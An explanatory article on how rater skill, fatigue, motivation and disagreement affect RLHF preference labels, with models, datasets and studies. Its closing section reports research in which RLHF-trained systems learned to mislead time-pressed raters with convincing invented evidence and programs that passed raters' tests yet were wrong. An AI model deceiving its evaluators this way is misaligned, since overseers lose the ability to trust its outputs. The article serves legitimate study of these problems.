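# Modelling rater skill, fatigue and motivation in human feedback for AI training

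## What a rater's label records and how it can go wrong

Companies train AI systems partly on human judgements. Raters say which of two answers from a system is better, and the company then adjusts the system to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on it because nobody can define exactly what makes an answer good. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy signal used in place of such a definition.

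Anyone who supplies such judgements, paid or unpaid, is a rater. Raters differ in knowledge and effort, and the same rater may do worse at the end of a long session than at the start. Standard training methods ignore these differences. Research on rater skill, fatigue and motivation tries to measure and account for them, using tools from statistics, psychology and contract economics.

### From the screen to the trained system

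The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees one prompt and two responses and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL's response was "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4's response was that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, with advice to check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

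The training record of that event holds only the prompt, the two responses and a note of which one the rater preferred. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the pipeline in four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, for instance by majority. Third, the developer fits a reward model to the result. Fourth, reinforcement learning tunes the AI system towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is often itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting system, because a heavily optimised system can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

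A label affects the finished system indirectly, by changing the reward model. The reward model then scores many responses that no rater saw, so a bad habit among raters can affect scores well beyond the pairs they judged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the system without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It increases the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed copy of the starting system. DPO uses the same labels and the same assumptions about how people choose as methods with a reward model, so a faulty label still does damage, but it affects the system directly.

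Those assumptions go back to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Because only differences matter, a score of 12 means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. It also points out that the choice of pairs limits what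 the model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the labels may teach crude preferences about format and refusals but little about subtle untruths.

A reward model is fitted by adjusting its scores in small steps to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. When the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose Ramaphosa. A label for Ramaphosa differs from that prediction by 27 percentage points, and the fitting procedure widens the score difference in proportion to that gap. A label for Zuma differs by 73 points and narrows the score difference. At these scores, one wrong label therefore changes the score difference about 2.7 times as much as one right label.

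The formula has no term for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, but real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards. A common fix gives each rater a rationality parameter, a number for how strongly quality affects that person's choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related objection that pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting weighs them, rather than a neutral "human preference". Part of the variation among raters is genuine disagreement, not error.

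### Who the raters are

Raters come from several groups. Crowd workers take small tasks through online platforms and are usually paid by the task or the hour. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers also contract experts, such as physicians or programmers, for their knowledge. Volunteers rate without pay because the subject or the project interests them.

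Ordinary users make up the remaining group. Some products show two answers and let the user click on the better one. Others offer only a thumb up or down, which rates a single response rather than comparing two. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that chats and coding sessions may be used in training when a user gives explicit feedback, for example through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise chooses to allow it. Users have an advantage over hired raters because they know why they asked the question. But they give feedback only when they feel like it, and a developer cannot easily test them or ask them to take a break.

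### One wrong label, several explanations

Whether a label is wrong depends on the target judgement, which is the judgement the collector wants labels to reflect. It may be a correct answer, a written standard or the opinion of a specified population. For the question about the president, it is the correct answer.

Skill is how closely a rater's careful judgements match the target, and it can differ by subject. Fatigue is a decline in performance that builds up with time spent working and goes away with rest. Motivation is the rater's willingness to make the effort to judge carefully. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats effort as the rater's choice, which the company cannot observe and has to infer from the labels.

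A rater might mark the Zuma answer as better for several reasons, and the training record would be identical in each case. She may have read both answers carefully but believed that Zuma still holds office, which is a failure of skill. She may know that he doesn't, but have hit the wrong button three hours into a session. She may earn a fixed sum per item and have clicked without reading. Or she may have taken the instructions to favour brevity, in which case her label is defensible.

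More data about the circumstances in which a label was given would help explain a wrong one, but the label itself doesn't record them and public datasets mostly lack them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls a label a "situated record" of a comparative judgement. It reports that the datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, and usually omit time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater had seen before. Repeating the comparison would also help, because a single label can't show whether the rater would choose the same way again. A rater with a false belief will probably choose Zuma again tomorrow, while a tired one probably won't after a night's sleep. A rater who clicks at random will choose him about half the time.

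Many preference tasks are harder still, because there is no fact to check. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name exhaustion, lack of expertise and effort-saving as causes of poor labels, but conclude that nobody can be certain a particular label is wrong when people may legitimately prefer different responses.

### A model of careless rating

What one can do is model a rater's behaviour over many comparisons. The model that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose supposes that a rater treats each comparison in one of two ways: she judges it with care, or she tosses a coin. It leads to

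$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A label of 1 means that the rater chose the first response, and a label of 0 means that she chose the second. A careful rater prefers the first response with probability $p$, which varies from pair to pair. The rater's attentiveness, $\eta$ (eta), is the share of comparisons she judges with care. With probability $\eta$ she is careful and chooses the first response with probability $p$; with probability $1-\eta$ she guesses and chooses it half the time. Adding the two cases gives $\eta p + (1-\eta)/2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

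For a pair with $p = 0.9$, a fully attentive rater chooses the first response 90% of the time, a rater with $\eta = 0.8$ chooses it 82% of the time, and one with $\eta = 0.5$ chooses it 70% of the time. When $p = 0.5$, every rater chooses the first response 50% of the time regardless of $\eta$, so the label gives no information about attention. Most pairs in PKU, one of the preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, are close to that even split.

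The formula also shows why skill and motivation are hard to distinguish even with many labels. Suppose careful experts choose the correct response to a medical question 90% of the time and careful novices 70% of the time. Experts who attend to only half of their comparisons and guess at random on the rest will also choose it 70% of the time. On that question, the inattentive experts and careful novices can't be told apart, however many raters the collector hires.

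*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) already included a coin-flipping rater. Contractors compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds over an average comparison. In fitting the reward model, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, or $\eta = 0.9$ in the present notation. They reasoned that people keep making some mistakes however large the difference in quality, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry formula lets the error rate fall towards zero. With $\eta = 0.9$, agreement never rises above 95%.

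Without the adjustment, a plain Bradley–Terry fit underestimates score differences. Given a very large number of labels on a single pair from raters with $\eta = 0.9$, it estimates a difference of 0.89 where careful raters would have produced 1, and 2.65 where they would have produced 4. The fit still ranks the two responses in the same order, but larger differences shrink by a greater proportion.

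It is uncertain how much carelessness real data contain. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite several studies that estimate the noise in many preference datasets at more than 20%. If each pair had one plainly better response and carelessness were the only source of error, 20% wrong labels would imply $\eta = 0.6$, with raters guessing on two comparisons in five. Neither condition holds in general, so 0.6 is better treated as the pessimistic end of a range.

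The model makes two simplifications. It gives a rater the same $\eta$ for every comparison, though people are surely more tempted to skip reading two long essays than two short sentences. It also treats an inattentive rater's choice as a coin toss. This is accurate for a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer, if the software shuffles the positions, but not for one who saves effort by always picking the longer answer.

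### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A rater who picks the longer answer makes systematic errors, which lean in a consistent direction, while a rater who tosses a coin makes random ones. Collecting more labels deals well with random error. If each rater independently picks the correct response 70% of the time, a single rater is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of eleven raters about 8% of the time, and a majority of fifty-one less than 1% of the time.

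When a systematic error leads most raters to the wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may favour a response because it is longer, or reward confidence when the answer is false. Suppose a wrong answer is long and assured, and 60% of careful raters prefer it. A majority of eleven raters picks the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. Raising attentiveness $\eta$ from 0.5 to 1 also lowers the share of correct labels, from 45% to 40%, unless the extra effort goes into checking facts and so changes $p$.

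Any of the three causes can produce random or systematic error. Tired raters add random error if they start guessing, but the error is systematic if they all choose the longer answer. Gaps in raters' knowledge likewise produce random error if they are scattered and systematic error if they follow a widespread misconception.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of systematic error in real preference data. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing datasets and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's stated views. More speculatively, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained distress at work might push many raters towards the same sort of response. In their illustration, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain style of answer by 15 percentage points. The average probability then shifts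 by 3 points, however many labels are collected. A response that would have been chosen 50% of the time is chosen 53% of the time, which a reward model would fit as a score difference of about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting system. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, not from preference ranking.

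Raters who work for one vendor on one schedule may make similar errors. Even if these shared conditions do not move the average, the labels then carry less information than the same number of independent ones. For groups of $n$ raters whose labels have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is the actual number of labels divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the thousand labels are worth about 48 independent ones. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

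## Deciding whether disagreement counts as error

The calculations about majorities assumed that one of the two responses was correct, but people dispute this for many prompts. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

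Suppose a rater prefers the response that gives 1963. If the developer has a written rule to use 1957, the rater has made an error. If the developer wants to know which answers Malaysians accept, her label is part of the finding and can't be wrong if it is sincere. The same label therefore lowers her measured skill only in the first case. A developer who scores raters before choosing between these aims learns only how often they agree with one another.

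### What makes a bad rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater can have, and each has its own kind of bad rater.

In the extension role, a rater applies the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train a language model to follow instructions. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they counted it against candidate raters if they agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. In this role, a rater who departs from the designers' judgement is a bad rater even if she is right about the world, and the designers can overrule her without giving a reason.

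In the evidence role, the rater tells the designers something they don't already know, either a fact or what a community thinks. If they want a fact, a bad rater is one who lacks the relevant knowledge, and when she and the designers disagree, the designers may be the ones who are wrong. If they want a community's opinion, the rater may be asked to judge what her neighbours think, and she fails if she misjudges their opinions. Or she may be asked for her own opinion as one member of a representative sample. An unusual opinion is then not an error, and she fails only if she misreports her opinion or has none.

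In the authority role, raters decide how the system should behave, much as a jury decides a case. Their labels count because the raters are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by those labels. An individual rater is bad only if she votes without considering the question or holds a view that nobody could reasonably call a view about harmfulness. The sample can more easily be bad, for instance because it leaves out a group that the system affects.

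A test that screens out dissenting raters can improve the data when raters are meant to apply a developer's rules, but distort it when they are meant to represent a population. Suppose 100 raters represent a population, and 70 of them prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If the developer's rules require bluntness, dismissing half of the other 30 improves the data. If the goal is to measure the population's opinion, the same dismissals raise the apparent support for the blunt answer from 70% to 82%, and the Bradley–Terry score difference from 0.85 to 1.54.

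Real projects often leave raters' role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose idea of harmless to use. One rater might apply what she takes to be company policy and another her own conscience, so they could disagree even if both were knowledgeable and careful. Coyne suspects this confusion partly explains the low agreement among raters in published work.

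### Why raters disagree

The best-known attempt to catalogue the causes of disagreement is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024. The researchers examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses: MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more of ten causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

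| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
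| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers pairs in which the AI system made a mistake. Raters disagree over these pairs when one of them misses the mistake or thinks it minor. A more knowledgeable or careful rater would be more likely to settle these disagreements than those in the other rows. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines a rater's error as a label given for an invalid reason, and attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in these two datasets to pure error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar distinction when preparing its training data, removing logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeping differences of opinion.

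The table probably makes disagreement look more principled than it is. When two answers differ in length, raters may have split over length, but a rater who clicked without reading could cause the same split. To judge whether length explains the disagreement, one would need to know how often answers also differ in length when all raters agree. The coding also involved judgement. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

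The form of the question can also create disagreement. Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysians three answers to each of 107 prompts on local issues, with three raters per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted two or more of the answers. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would give a similar figure, about 80%. The 65% rate still matters because a pairwise comparison makes a rater reject one of two answers when she may have been content with both.

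Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the items, the raters and the task format on disagreement. They took 720 prompts, each with two responses, from an Anthropic dataset and gave them to 33 graduate students. Two students judged each item, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two responses. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

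Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students disagreed sharply about different items in each. The overlap between the two sets of contested items was only 0.25, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.15 expected by chance. A student's comparison matched the preference implied by her own separate scores 60% of the time, barely more often than two students chose the same option in the comparison task (59%). If ties count as compatible with either choice, the figures are 88% and 81%.

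Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the items. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but they agreed only moderately with the students' preferences. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in every setting, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the choice of raters. However, the students did not label the items twice in the same format, so some of the apparent effect of format may be due to students changing their minds, as they might have done anyway.

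### Answers without an opinion behind them

A rater may read both responses carefully and still have no preference. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse showed that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it also affects AI training. They use Converse's term, non-attitude, for an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording may change it. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both from genuine preferences and from measurement artefacts, such as misreading the task.

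In the attentiveness model, a non-attitude, meaning the rater has no preference, corresponds to $p = 0.5$, so she is equally likely to choose either label however hard she concentrates. Replacing her would not help if nobody else has a preference either.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A collector can show the rater the same item at another time, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare her answers to different items that involve the same value. They take changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes and changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences. A change with the order suggests that she is taking shortcuts. Scattered answers across related items could mean either that she has no opinion or that her opinion is unsettled. None of the checks would detect that two raters disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes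 it to mean "comforting", since each could answer consistently.

They checked raters' consistency over time on PRISM, where raters scored responses out of 100. Among 683 pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, and scoring different responses differently is not inconsistent. Forty-four of the 136 had the same prompt, response and AI model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54.

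Such gaps are good evidence that scores are unstable, but the explanations for them are less secure. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They had to infer the rater's state of mind from the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar formulas as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them, but a bored rater or a slip of the hand could produce the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes does not show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

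To check the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 online raters each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. Raters' scores for the two prompts in these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, but in 7.9% of cases raters scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

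One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The reactor prompts received average scores of 80 and 65, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

### Whether the inconsistent raters were wrong

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. Given how the researchers measured inconsistency, these changes do not show that the excluded raters had made the original labels wrong.

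They did not use repeated prompts for this test. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the rater's scores across prompts within the theme. The denominator is the variance expected from the same number of her scores picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means she gives similar scores to prompts on that theme.

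But prompts on the same theme can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues built their collection from graded versions of requests, ranging from innocent to dangerous. For five prompts on one theme, in order of increasing harm, one rater might give scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and another 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. They agree on the order, and each might repeat their scores exactly next week. If each has an overall variance of 900, the first rater's ratio is 0.07 and the second's is 1.11, so by this measure the rater who makes finer distinctions looks inconsistent.

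Across the dataset, raters with lower ratios tended to give higher average harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a permissive bias among unstable raters. The example also suggests that it could equally mean that strict raters give uniformly high scores to anything on a sensitive theme.

The 13 points are the difference between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves contributed equal numbers of scores, removing one would move the overall average by only about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

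To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the published figure is 18.6%. That is close to the combined share for both halves (28 of 150, or 18.7%), although a smaller set of prompts could also produce it.

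Labels on borderline prompts flip easily, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many such prompts. Their design called for 64% of the prompts to have a harm level between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing half of the raters at random would also flip some labels, and the number flipped would be the natural comparison for the 17.

Even a perfect measure of inconsistency couldn't show that a rater was wrong, because Li and colleagues had asked people to apply their own values, so the dataset contains no correct answers. They found that liberal and more educated raters tended to give lower harm scores, although such traits explained only a small part of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably doesn't single out one demographic group, but it may still remove a point of view. They acknowledge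 that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

### The same comparison three days later

A more direct test is to ask people the same question again, but public preference datasets seldom allow this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small test of this kind. For questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, participants compared an answer that drew on personal information about them with one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

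These people were judging which answer they themselves would rather receive, so a lack of expertise can't explain the changes. Strength of preference may matter. Participants chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test their reward model.

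If a rater picks her usual favourite with probability $q$ each time, independently, she makes the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 68% when $q = 0.8$. On this simple model, which ignores ties, someone who knew her usual favourite for every pair would still predict a single label correctly only 80% of the time. We can't tell from the 68% whether she was distracted or undecided, because a rater with firm preferences and an attentiveness of 0.6 would repeat herself at that rate, and so would a fully attentive rater who leans 80 to 20 on every pair.

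With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range is wider if some of the ten people are more consistent than others. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval is roughly −7 to 37 points.

The 68% suggests that format only partly explains why Dsouza and Kovatchev's students matched themselves 60% of the time, though the two tasks differ too much to simply subtract one figure from the other. Other kinds of judgement may be steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that raters' similarity judgements were highly stable when they saw the same pair of responses again after a long delay with the order reversed.

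### Sorting tasks by their target

Before hiring raters, a collector can ask what would settle a dispute between two careful people. The answer sorts most tasks into three groups.

1. If a source, a calculation or an experiment would settle it, the task has a right answer. An example is whether the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957. The collector should check that the wording allows only one answer, as "When did Malaysia become independent?" does not. A rater who gets the fact wrong has made an error even if most people agree with her.

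2. If a document would settle it, the task has a written standard. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind gave raters rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Whether a response breaks that rule is a question about the rule, and a rater who applies her own idea of good advice has made an error. It helps to have two of the rule's authors label a sample separately first. If they disagree, the rule needs rewriting before anyone uses it to score raters.

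3. If one could only ask more people, the target is a population's opinion. Zhang and colleagues' examples include two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky". The collector has to name the population, perhaps users who ask for comic verse, then sample from it and record how opinion divides. A 60–40 split is then a result, and down-weighting contested pairs in training would discard part of it.

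Some tasks belong to more than one group, and Coyne recommends splitting them. For an answer about chest pain, doctors could check the medical facts, trained raters could check whether it follows the developer's rule on when to recommend emergency care, and patients could judge the tone. A pilot that shows people some questions twice would also help. If hardly anyone repeats their choice on a question, the collector can add a "no preference" option or drop the question.

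## Deciding how expert the raters must be

The answer about chest pain needs both doctors, who know the subject, and trained raters, who know the developer's instructions, which a doctor has no reason to have read. Both groups also need time to study the answer and a way to check it, such as a search engine. People call all of this expertise, but a collector gets each part differently, by hiring for subject knowledge, teaching the instructions, and paying for longer tasks and better software.

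### Knowledge, training and time

Subject knowledge matters most when a rater can't look the answer up. A physician takes years to learn which symptoms are alarming, and a rater can get only part of that knowledge from a search engine. But a careful rater with a browser can check in a minute whether Jacob Zuma is still president, and so will do as well as a political scientist. Some tasks need both knowledge and time. Even an experienced programmer may miss a bug if she can't run the program.

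Raters who apply a written standard need, above all, training in its instructions. An accountant who has never studied DeepMind's rule against financial advice may apply her profession's idea of advice, and so label less accurately than a trained layperson. When the goal is to measure a population's opinion, such training can do harm, because it teaches raters to give the developer's opinion instead of their own. Coyne adds that people recruited to collectively represent a community's views need no special qualification.

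Claimed credentials are an unreliable guide to subject knowledge. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with training in English scored 80.8%, although English was their second language and the crowd workers were native speakers. The paper suggests the recruitment platform's category, "English language", did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The researchers would have learned more from a short test on the task than they did from the workers' profiles.

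### How developers have chosen raters

Two projects from 2022 took opposite approaches to choosing raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels, using the 75% threshold described earlier. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who were training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, did not filter raters by agreement and largely let them use their own ideas of help and harm. When the researchers later compared labels, they agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time. On Coyne's account, that low agreement is a defect if the raters were meant to stand in for the researchers, but useful information if they were meant to report what ordinary people prefer.

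Recent press accounts describe a shift towards hiring professionals and paying them to write criteria as well as rate. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. She worked for Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

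The article explains the change by pointing out that a computer can check whether a program runs, so AI systems can learn programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies are therefore paying professionals to write lists of criteria for such work, which trained raters can apply without being experts. But the professionals have to anticipate the mistakes, and a rater who follows their list may pass an answer that is wrong in a way they didn't foresee.

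Experts do not always rate within their field. Katya's next project was to assess conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer required her to join a video briefing 45 minutes after signing the contract.

Smaller teams may do some of the labelling themselves. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, fewer than 20 trained raters labelled pairs by hand, and some of the researchers helped to speed up the work. Software produced most of the remaining labels, using the human labels as a guide.

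### Comparing crowd workers with experts

Hiring more crowd workers can make up for their random errors, but not for a shared tendency to rate higher or lower than experts. They showed such a tendency when judging empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings on 21 aspects of empathy across four datasets. Agreement between the two groups, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. The researchers suggest that crowd workers lacked training in the theories of empathy behind the rating scales. If so, the experts' advantage was partly familiarity with the instructions, and a course might remove some of the gap.

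Experts do not always give reliable judgements either. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) studied judgements of answers written by people and by AI systems that retrieve documents before responding (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Agreement among crowd workers averaged 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers corrected for each worker's estimated competence, though such corrections tend to raise agreement by giving less weight to people who disagree. The researchers also gave 30 of the items to experts, who agreed with one another more often than the crowd did but still failed to produce a reliable vote. The experts often chose a neutral option, which crowd workers tended to avoid, so some of the crowd's disagreement may come from people taking a side when they saw little difference.

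Experts' agreement can also vary widely within a single task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support written by language models. Their agreement was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it helped the user see the problem differently, and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). If a collector hired one such expert to judge endorsement, the ratings would reflect that expert's opinion.

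*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested a larger crowd but had no expert group. It asked 468 Prolific workers to assess 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five assessments per response and ten per worker. A typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the workers' average. The model predicted the group's view better than a typical member did, which shows that individual workers were noisy but not whether o3 or the workers were right. When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or spent too little time, but did not test either explanation.

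A similar pattern appears in the labelling of ordinary texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took 20 texts from each of 14 published papers. Crowd workers' agreement with the other human coders averaged 0.20, against 0.33 for language models, and the models agreed more with those coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, which suggests that many of the texts were hard for everyone.

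### Raters short of time

A collector needs questions with known answers to measure how often raters are wrong, because agreement figures don't show this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with raters who were neither careless nor obviously unqualified. For a reading task they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each rater saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and an AI system's argument for the answer it had chosen. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

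The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes, but the raters had only three. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer the questions if they had enough time.

Each rater judged some responses from before RLHF and some from after it, without knowing which were which. The researchers trained the reading system once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI systems. They rewarded the programming system for passing two simple tests.

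| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements in error, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The systems' answers became barely more accurate, but raters approved more of the wrong ones. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The later arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The later programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote but failed other tests.

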